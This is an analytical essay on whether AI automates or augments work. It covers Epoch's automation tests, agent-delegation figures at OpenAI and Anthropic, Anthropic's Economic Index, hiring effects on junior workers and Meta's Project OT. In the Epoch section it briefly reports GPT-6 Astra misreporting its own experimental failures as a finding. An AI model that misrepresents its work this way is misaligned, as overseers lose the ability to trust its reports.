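Newer work suggests that people still have something to contribute but that it is hard to use. Autor and Manyika's example of 2,133 medical cases, in which doctors and AI together did better than AI alone, is encouraging. The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues is less so. It compared groups of three people with Anthropic's Sonnet model on the same safety-related questions. Neither had help from the other, and the results divide as follows:

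| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The AI was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On another 12.7 per cent of the questions, the AI was wrong but people were right, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0 per cent. But no one can choose that reliably. Shi and colleagues tried rules such as choosing whichever answer came with more confidence, in 260 combinations of tasks, models and settings. Even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than the better of the people or the AI alone.

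Showing people more of the AI's thinking didn't solve the problem. In one version, the AI listed its three best answers in random order, with reasons. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11 per cent of the time on questions about whether a model was lying.

Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and AI made many mistakes, so the possible gain is probably smaller in work that AI already does well. They also found that the mistakes of people and AI overlapped less than those of two different AI models. A firm that replaced its human checker with a second model would therefore lose some of the benefit of an independent check.

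### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

If people no longer added anything, a firm could give AI its ordinary work and use the results unchanged. Epoch tested this on its own work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), giving six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to one another, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

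The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong and her colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean that they are 65 per cent of the way to automating the work.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the finished report might well have believed it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required them to use judgement or pick up a style from examples.

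Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people, which makes them poor replacements for the person who checks that output.

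These tests are good evidence against leaving people out of research like Epoch's now. They don't measure how well staff and AI perform together, or whether fixing a model's work takes less time than starting from scratch. Eleven tasks at one organisation also can't represent the economy. But Epoch's staff could see what was wrong with the models' work, so they could still contribute.

Other tests support the same conclusion. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and asks human judges whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8 per cent of projects, so a client who relied on it alone would usually have received inferior work.

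OpenAI most wants to automate AI research, but this has proved difficult too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing for their experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the published method's improvement. This was an early test against a single method.

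Supporters of automation can reply that all these scores are rising. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored only 2.5 per cent when the index first appeared. When Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February 2026, AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

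In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Claude model "almost" AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that the model is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that most jobs involve more than a computer. People may therefore stop adding value to some tasks years before others. A firm that dismissed its staff because of this trend would still have to do the remaining tasks in the meantime. Unger and Narayanan write that a small but growing number of businesses are becoming interested in collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation.

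### Abundance

Even if people could keep a place in the work, it might be better if they didn't have to. The argument for wanting full automation can be set out like this:

1. The number of people and the hours they can work limit what an economy produces, while AI workers can be copied.
2. Full automation would therefore bring far more goods, medicine and scientific discovery.
3. It would also free people from work they would rather not do.
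4. Most people would share in these benefits.
5. Full automation would therefore make most people's lives better, and sooner is better than later.

Barnett and colleagues emphasise medical benefits most. They expect automated research to extend the lives of billions of people alive today, and they think it might also end chronic pain and let people control their moods precisely. *Three AI Futures*, an article in a computing society's magazine, describes a hopeful future in which automation supplies food, energy and essential services at almost no cost, organisations have no staff, and a basic income supports people without jobs.

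The example of the ten-task job gives supporters a good argument for full automation, even though a scientist with a very capable assistant could also find new drugs. Output depends on the number of workers until AI takes over the last task, so the final step towards full automation could bring the largest gain in production as well as the largest loss of work.

Other limits would remain. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials in patients. If AI did all the laboratory work instantly, the drug would still take six years. More laboratory capacity would let companies test more drugs at once, but they would also need more patients. The benefits of full automation would probably arrive more slowly than one would expect from the number of AI researchers.

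Freedom from toil would benefit anyone with a dull, painful or dangerous job, but automation may not reach those jobs first. Current AI is best at computer work, and the workers Ranjit and colleagues surveyed associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity and happiness. Cleaners and warehouse staff might have to wait for better robots while designers lost work they enjoyed. What people would do after their work was automated also matters, but someone who dislikes their job has less reason to worry about that than someone who loves it.

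The most doubtful step is the claim that most people would share in the benefits. Today, most adults get their income from their own work or a relative's. If AI did all the work, its owners would receive the income first, and everyone else would depend on them or on the government. Some supporters reply that people would still earn wages.

### Why scarce computing power might preserve work

In Meta's August essay, Mark Zuckerberg points out that most people farmed before the industrial revolution and that machines freed them for other work. He expects AI to do the same. The obvious objection is that displaced farmers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, whereas a superintelligence could do the new jobs too. Zuckerberg answers that computing power will be scarce, so its owners will use it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people.

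Comparative advantage means that this could happen even if AI were better at everything. Suppose that AI using one hour of computing power, and a person working for an hour, could produce either of the following:

| | Research results | Market reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The AI is better at both research and writing reports. If each research result sells for $2, an hour of computing produces $200 worth of research. Using that hour to write ten reports instead means giving up $200, or $20 per report. A person who spends an hour writing five reports gives up only one research result, worth $2, so it makes sense to leave the reports to people. An employer would pay a person up to $100 an hour for this work, because getting five reports from the AI would cost the same.

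In general, if *r* is the price of an hour of computing, *a* is how many reports the AI can write in that hour, and *h* is how many a person can write, then

highest possible wage = *r* × *h* / *a*

The person can keep the job while this limit falls:

| | Price of computing per hour | Reports by AI per hour | Highest wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $200 | 10 | $100 |
| AI writes reports ten times as fast | $200 | 100 | $10 |
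| Computing also becomes ten times cheaper | $20 | 100 | $1 |

Even in the last row, the person has a comparative advantage in reports. If the AI still produces 100 research results an hour, it gives up one of them for each report, while a person gives up only a fifth of one. But a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage, or even a job. Few people could live on $1 an hour, and if finding, managing and paying a worker cost the employer $5 an hour, nobody would offer the job.

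For wages to hold up, the price of computing would have to rise as fast as AI improved at the work people do. If the number of valuable inventions is unlimited, as Zuckerberg believes, demand for computing may be strong. But supply is growing quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* for 8 October that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. His upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

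Computing power is scarce today, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) observes that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. But an employer who finds the best model too expensive can use a cheaper one, so the scarcity doesn't necessarily mean that people will keep the work. The limit on wages depends on the price of the cheapest AI that can do the job well enough.

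Low wages might not matter if everything else became cheap too. At $1 an hour, the person in the example could still buy the same five reports as before. If food and housing prices fell as fast as the price of reports, nobody would be worse off. But land and energy prices might not fall, because the supply of both is harder to increase and data centres need them. People could also still charge more for anything that customers wanted only from a person, such as a live concert.

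Barnett has made a similar argument. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. His reasoning relied largely on fixed supplies of land and energy. Barnett later helped found a company that aims to automate all work, so he evidently doesn't think people need wages to benefit from automation.

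Mechanize answers that redistribution would spread the gains. In a passage that Drago quotes, the company argues that governments already tax the rich heavily and spend much of the money on social programmes, even though the rich would prefer otherwise. It expects this to continue, and thinks most people would end up with living standards far above what anyone today considers prosperous. A fully automated economy could afford this, since if output were ten times as large, a tenth of it would equal all of today's output.

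But full automation would also remove the bargaining power people get from their work. Drago denies that Qatar, which Mechanize cites as a success, is typical of oil-dependent states. Barnett, too, has written that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. He concluded that AGI might well be bad for them in that case, because they might not be able to live on their wages.

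## How much work is delegated to AI now

Full automation is still hypothetical, but AI developers already hand much of their own work to agents. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

Running time is a poor measure of delegation, which means handing over a whole task and receiving the result with little exchange in between. An agent can run all day under close supervision or finish a delegated task in ten minutes, so the ratio doesn't measure the share of research that AI now does.

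### Inside OpenAI

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the 3.1 workdays into 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human time. The total covers agents that researchers start and the further agents that those agents start, many of them running at once.

Agent time doesn't measure how much work agents do, so 3.1 agent days out of every 4.1 doesn't mean that agents do 76 per cent of OpenAI's research. If a researcher sets ten agents to look for the same bug and one finds it after an hour, that counts as ten hours of agent time, although a single engineer might have found the bug just as quickly. An agent that takes twenty minutes to write a program that would have taken a person all day adds only twenty minutes.

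OpenAI reports that its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in August, at customer prices. At $600 a day, that would be $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it announced its automated research intern in September. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no required success rate. People also still have to define the tasks, which can be the hardest part of research, so a system could meet the definition and be useful without being able to direct research itself.

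To see what researchers delegate, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a classification from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases:

- Decide what to work on and where to put resources.
- Design ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training, tests and hardware.
- Analyse the results.
- Communicate findings and decisions.

In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what they wrote.

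This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI measured output in tokens. A decision takes far fewer tokens than the code that carries it out. If an agent wrote 100 tokens choosing an experiment and 100,000 tokens of code to run it, planning would make up about 0.1 per cent of its output, even though the agent had made the decision. An agent also makes many small choices while writing code, and some of those may affect the research more than anything labelled as planning.

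OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which of its researchers' requests to agents had succeeded and how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once.

The published figure does not distinguish a correction that rescued the project from a brief answer to a question. It also doesn't show what would have happened without the intervention. A researcher may have interrupted an agent that was about to succeed, or may have changed her mind about what she wanted. Still, a large share of the longer successes were joint work between people and agents, and a success that needed a person's help would not count toward METR's time horizon.

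OpenAI's researchers are also writing code faster and running more experiments per person, though the company's computing power has grown as well. It warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these activities, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's effort. If a share *s* of a project's time goes on work that AI makes *k* times faster, then

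speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

If coding takes half of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Coding then takes 9 per cent of the researcher's time, and the other 91 per cent goes to work that AI has not sped up. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

Agents took over some work that colleagues used to do. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions so that it could work on other improvements. An agent that helps a stuck researcher augments that researcher, but it also takes over a task from the colleague who used to help.

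### Inside Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), an October study by the company's own economists, found that by August agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. That ratio excludes agents that run entirely by themselves, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. The Korean-language summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) reports a ratio of 19 to 1 in the research organisation alone.

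Anthropic and OpenAI have not agreed on what to count, so the sixfold gap between their figures does not show that Anthropic's researchers delegate six times as much as OpenAI's. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Anthropic's sessions waiting for a person. A company that counted whole sessions would therefore report five times as many agent-hours as one that counted only active time.

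The waiting is why Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. They estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results for four groups:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
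| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent forty hours only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. Much of it may not need reading, since a program can test code and an agent's working notes may not matter. But the engineer still needs a way to identify the parts that matter, so "human supervision" at this scale has to mean sampling, automated tests and trust in other agents' checks.

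Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this meta-work, and its share of employees' sessions with Claude rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Some of it automates the management of agents. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts other agents' requests by importance, and agents that review one another's output. One engineer complained that agents report trivial problems as urgently as serious ones.

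Hochstein, a software engineer, connects this with a principle from 1980s safety research that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. The principle is a good description of what happens to the people who keep their jobs at Anthropic. Median time in meetings rose by 20 per cent in a year, partly because the company grew. The principle doesn't predict how many people a company will need for the new kind of work.

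Output has risen. Anthropic's engineers each submitted about five times as many code changes in August as in December. The Korean summary describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters' output rose substantially after they switched, and their colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people, though some of the code that was kept may not have been worth writing. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers didn't adopt agents at random. Those with the most suitable work may have adopted them first.

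The change in hiring is clearer. Junior staff made up 27 per cent of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 and 9 per cent in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent. But Wallstreetcn reports that the company tripled in size over the past year and that the number of technical jobs kept rising. If technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 in every 100 staff to 42 in 300.

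In an April survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Advertised junior positions also fell sharply after December, though a company preparing for rapid growth might prefer experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. Managers told the researchers they now looked for judgment and the ability to work independently more than for technical expertise. Hochstein shares Rohde's worry that companies that hire fewer juniors will eventually run short of experts.

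Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), summarising The Guardian, reports that outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the study, since the company might soon sell shares to the public. The study describes employees as "a thin layer atop a growing contingent of AI agents", which would appeal to investors in a company that sells agents. Anthropic's staff also have early access to its models and are unusually keen to use them. The figures are a good guide to what an AI developer can delegate today, but they don't show well how much a hospital or a builder delegates.

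### Five kinds of conversation

Anthropic has also published the longest data series on how its customers use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses an AI classifier to sort samples of conversations with Claude into five types.

| Type | What the person does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little further input | Automation |
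| Feedback loop | Responds to each result until the task is finished, for example by asking for a more casual email | Automation |
| Task iteration | Develops a piece of work together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for knowledge or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check or improve the person's own work | Augmentation |

Anthropic's dashboard distinguishes the two groups by whether people prefer to "collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude". That is close to the ordinary meaning of augmentation and automation, but the line between feedback loops and task iteration is thin. Someone who asks for an email and then requests a lighter tone has taken part in writing it. In the Index, this would count as automation if Claude did nearly all the work, and as augmentation if the two developed the email together.

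The Index covers Claude's chat service separately from its programming interface, through which a company's own software sends requests to the model.

| Index report | Augmentation in chat | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 57% | Not covered |
| September 2025 | 47% | 77% automation |
| January 2026 | 52% | Mostly automation |
| Mid-2026 | No overall figure in the main report | No overall figure in the main report |

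Chat use shifted towards automation during 2025, then partly shifted back. In the September 2025 report, automation narrowly exceeded augmentation for the first time. The 52 per cent figure in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* comes from a sample taken in November 2025. The underlying Anthropic report attributes automation's dominance in the programming interface to the way programs use a model.

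The 77 per cent may partly reflect how programs use Claude, though Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) treated it as a sign that businesses would rather automate than collaborate. A program normally sends one instruction and takes one answer, so almost anything it does looks like delegation. If a law firm's software sends Claude a clause, shows the suggested wording to a lawyer and lets her rewrite it, Anthropic sees only a request and a reply. Its classifier would probably count that as automation, although the lawyer did part of the work. The chat data can mislead in the opposite direction. A manager who spends an hour refining a report with Claude is collaborating, even if she used to pay an analyst to write it.

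Anthropic has also changed its methods. Earlier reports used samples from a single week, while the latest report uses conversations sampled every day and combines ordinary chat with Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. Anthropic explains in the report that chat transcripts no longer capture how people use its models, because so much of the work has moved to agents.

That movement could keep the chat figure steady while delegation grew. If 48 per cent of 1,000 chats and 80 per cent of 100 coding-agent sessions were automated, the overall share would be 51 per cent. If the number of agent sessions rose to 1,000 and nothing else changed, the overall share would rise to 64 per cent, while the chat figure would stay at 48 per cent.

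The Index also counts a quick translation and an agent's afternoon of work as one conversation each. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its coding agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026, 80.6 per cent of individual users of Codex, its equivalent, had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than half an hour, and 70.2 per cent had made one for work that would take over an hour. These figures measure how many people have tried delegating such work, not how often they do it.

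### How the product changes delegation

The same people might delegate more simply because a product encourages it. The latest Index report rates how much Claude decides by itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of task, and the rest came from people doing different tasks.

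People who wrote a blog post in chat or Cowork typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times, whereas the typical Claude Code session for the same task contained a single human prompt. Claude Code users more often choose the most capable models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained between the products among sessions that used Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model.

This supports the argument that developers influence how people work through product design, but it doesn't prove it, because someone who already wants to hand over a blog post may choose Claude Code for that reason. An experiment that assigned people to one product or the other would separate the two explanations, and Anthropic could run one cheaply.

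The report also offers some evidence for augmentation. In work conversations, tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as tasks from the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic concludes that this looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it, because users contributed more when Claude did. The number of turns shows that people stayed involved, but not whether they and Claude did better together than either would have alone.

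### Why the same data give 52 or 79 per cent

A 2026 paper that used the Index's data on individual tasks put augmentation at 78.7 per cent, compared with the 52 per cent that Anthropic reported for chats in November 2025. Two choices that anyone using the data must make could each produce a gap of about this size.

The measured share of augmentation depends partly on whether researchers count conversations or tasks. Suppose people have 900 conversations about a common programming task, and 45 per cent are augmenting. They have another 100 conversations spread over nine rarer tasks, and 85 per cent of those are augmenting. Counted by conversation, augmentation is 49 per cent. If each of the ten tasks has equal weight, it is 81 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first describes what people mostly do with Claude, and the second describes the typical task, however rarely anyone does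 it.

The split between automation and augmentation also depends on how feedback loops are classified. The first Index report counted them as automation, and they made up about 15 per cent of conversations. Counting them as augmentation would have raised augmentation's share from 57 to 72 per cent, with no change in how people used Claude.

Anthropic uses another weighting when it estimates how exposed jobs are to AI, giving automated use of a task full weight and augmenting use half. An occupation whose members did every task together with Claude would thus count as half as exposed as one whose members delegated every task. That is a reasonable guess about risk, but it assumes that automation threatens jobs more than augmentation does, which researchers studying employment might want to find out.

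A company can quote the higher figure to present its product as a partner, or the 77 per cent from the programming interface to advertise savings. Readers need to know what was counted, and where, before they can interpret the difference between two such percentages.

### Few layoffs, fewer hires

To learn what happens at the companies behind the data, Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds, trucking companies and startups. Anthropic published the findings on 23 November in *Working with AI* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the researchers chose the businesses for variety and didn't try to represent the economy.

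Two-thirds of the companies in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described automation eliminating someone's job. Most of those companies planned to handle more business with the staff they already had. Roughly one in three of the reductions came from leaving a post empty after someone resigned. One company installed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 per cent.

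Layoff figures would miss nearly all of this. If 120 of a firm's 1,000 employees leave in a year and it replaces none of them, it shrinks by 12 per cent without dismissing anyone. The people affected are those it would have hired, who may not know that the jobs would have existed. The estimate of how many people this affects comes from managers, who have to imagine how much they would have hired without AI.

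Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) reports that nine companies had also cut outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. The lost work would not appear on their own payrolls either. One startup said it would need four times as many employees without AI, though it might never have been able to afford them.

Judging from the interviews, employers seem to get most of the benefit. Huxiu reported that, among uses with a clear benefit, 55 per cent raised the company's output, 19 per cent cut its costs and 7 per cent directly benefited employees. Only 1 per cent gave employees more rest. One executive found that staff were reluctant to say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week they had saved walking their dogs.

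One company decided it no longer needed junior analysts, because executives could use AI to search its databases themselves. AI augmented the executives but eliminated the analysts' job. Neely points out that juniors learn what to question in a result by writing such searches and defending them. When AI became able to draft some of a law firm's documents, the firm had junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together so that the juniors could still acquire the seniors' judgment. The firm was paying for training that juniors had previously received while doing work it could bill to clients.

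### Young workers

National data show something similar but are harder to interpret. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. It did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

A gap that large need not affect national unemployment much. Suppose young people in highly exposed jobs would normally make up 2 per cent of the workforce. If 19 per cent of those jobs were missing, the country would have about 0.4 per cent fewer jobs, and many of those affected would find other work or go back to university. The study is therefore compatible with the view of Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Fortune (2026) reported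 that unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an earlier paper by the same three economists (2025), applied the Economic Index's categories of automating and augmenting use to occupations and compared employment using payroll records. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, but did not fall in the same way where use was mostly augmenting. This agrees with the patent data, in which automation reduced an occupation's employment and augmentation raised it.

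Part of the contrast might reflect differences between the occupations. People automate a lot of programming, and technology companies also cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The economists still found a decline among young workers when they excluded technology firms. The comparison also relies on the Index's categories, so counting feedback loops as augmentation instead of automation could reclassify some occupations. And the Index measures how people use Claude, which may differ from how an employer handles the same task.

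Anthropic's March 2026 study found weaker evidence of the same trend. TechInformed reports that young people were on average 14 per cent less likely to move into exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. Some of those who didn't move into these occupations may have stayed in their existing jobs, chosen other occupations or returned to education. The study also found that official forecasts of employment growth to 2034 were 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in exposure, but a forecast isn't proof that AI is having an effect.

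Together, the interviews and the payroll data make it likely that AI has reduced entry-level openings in some kinds of office work, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Interest rates, earlier overhiring and conditions in particular industries also affect young workers first, because a company that wants to save money can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss people.

### Augmented, or left over

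Many of the people in these studies now choose tasks for agents and check the results. This can be described as augmentation, because each person produces much more than before, or less optimistically as AI taking over every other part of their job.

Both descriptions can be true of the same person. The engineer whose agents produce 424 hours of reading a week can get far more software written than she could two years ago. She also writes much less of it herself, and spends more time answering agents and sitting in meetings. Licklider asked whether anyone had planned the operators' role in the control systems of the 1950s, and the same question applies to her job.

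In *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, Cawley (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of one approach, which was to move jobs "toward the tasks that AI can’t yet accomplish". This defines the human role as whatever AI can't do, so the role will shrink whenever AI improves unless the employer adds new work to it. OpenAI's list of the decisions that its people "still" make can be read the same way.

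The tasks left to people can still be valuable. In January 2026, McCrory told Axios that Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks people gave it, which made human direction and oversight more valuable (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). OpenAI's record of interventions supports this for longer research tasks. Researchers intervened more than half the time, which would have been unnecessary if agents could do the tasks equally well alone. People therefore add something for now, even if their employers would be willing to do without them later.

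Amodei also expects people to become more productive at whatever part of their jobs AI doesn't do. But even if demand grows enough to keep everyone employed, workers would spend their whole day on that part, and they may not be good at it or like it.

Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. Those who delegated most, measured by their share of automated sessions, were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding another job. Overall, 57 per cent of respondents said AI had made their skills more valuable, and this group was more likely to say so. They also reported learning as much as everyone else, though Anthropic warns that people can lose skills without noticing.

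Around 30 per cent of these respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees, and only 12 per cent were women. People who had already lost work to AI may have been less inclined to fill in a survey from an AI company. Enthusiasm for AI could also explain both the delegation and the optimism. Anthropic still found the same relationship after allowing for how long people had used Claude, but that is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

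Workers in their first year estimated that AI could do a larger share of their tasks than workers with at least 15 years' experience did, by about 10 percentage points. Ten per cent of respondents thought it likely that they would lose their own job within a year, but over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60 per cent. This resembles Gans's model, in which the top job survives and the less expert one disappears. For a senior lawyer or engineer, directing agents looks like augmentation, but a junior who mainly carried out well-defined tasks has less work to direct and fewer chances to learn how to direct it.

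The best evidence will come from what employers do as agents improve. A company that wants people's judgment should keep training people to have it even when agents can do the routine work. The law firm that reviews drafts with its juniors is doing that. Anthropic has mostly moved people to other work. A product design team that wrote short text for its website handed the writing to AI in the spring of 2026, and then began writing prompts and tests for Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employees with at least a year at the company were 50 per cent more likely to change departments in any month of 2026 than in 2025. Such moves were possible at a company that tripled in size, but a firm with no new departments to fill would have had to find the team other work or lay it off.

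## Whether stated visions have constrained later decisions

A stated vision constrains a company if it leads the company to do something costly that it would not otherwise have done. A promise never to sell accounting agents does not constrain a developer if no customer wants them, because keeping the promise costs nothing. Nor does it constrain the developer if a court has already banned such agents, because the developer would have kept them off the market anyway.

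Constraint is hard to show because nobody can observe what a company would have done without its statement. Companies tend to publish visions that fit plans they already have, so conduct that matches a vision may owe nothing to it. The opposite mistake is possible too. If engineers never propose a product because it would clash with the company's stated aims, the decision leaves no trace. Good evidence would be a document in which managers reject a profitable plan and cite the statement, or a rival that had made no such statement, faced the same choice and decided differently. Outsiders rarely get either, but they can at least sort the outcomes:

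- Kept at a cost: the company gave up money, time or computing power to do what it had said.
- Kept at no cost: it did what it had said, and probably would have anyway.
- Reworded: it changed the text in a way that asks less, or something different, of it.
- Dropped: it withdrew the statement or acted against it.
- Too early to say: the occasion for keeping the statement has not yet come.

A promise that a company eventually drops may still have constrained it for years.

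### Meta's vision and Meta's staff

In his July 2025 letter for Meta, Zuckerberg wrote that the next few years would probably settle whether superintelligence gave individuals more power or became "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". The following January, he and his senior managers met at his Hawaii compound and drew up a plan for Meta's own workforce, which Reuters describes in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller "talent-dense" groups would oversee it. Under the plan, called Project OT for "Organisation Transformation", executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60 per cent, with layoffs in May and November.

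Meta confirmed the project existed. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, the company said that the 60 per cent figure applied only to certain teams, that every scenario allowed for moving people to other work, and that it never meant to cut its whole workforce by that much.

In April Meta began installing software on American employees' computers to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) quotes a memo in which the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct, review and improve them. He wanted agents to notice where people had felt the need to step in, so that the agents would do better next time. Employees' corrections would therefore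 help reduce the need for later ones. In a milder public explanation, a Meta spokesman said that agents meant to help people with everyday computer tasks need real examples of people using computers.

Both explanations can be true, since the same records can train an assistant or a replacement. Unger and Narayanan take the harsher view that Meta was studying its employees "the better to replace them". Meta had also set up an engineering team to build agents that could do most of the work of building, testing and shipping its products.

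On the night of 19 May, a few hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off the planning for November. The next day Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10 per cent of its staff, and that week it moved 7,000 people into AI roles, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work* (2026).

If the vision had caused this reversal, it would be the best example of constraint in the industry. But Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind, and there are three other possible causes. Employees were in open revolt. Some investors doubted that Meta was getting much for its spending on AI. The agents were also disappointing. In June Bosworth reported that code changes to internal platforms had risen 220 per cent in a year, while changes that reached users had risen only 36 per cent. Major technical and security incidents were up 40 per cent.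 In July Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not improved as fast as he expected, but that he still expected the benefits within three to six months. His remarks suggest that he postponed the plan because the technology was late, and there is no report of him saying that the plan contradicted his letter.

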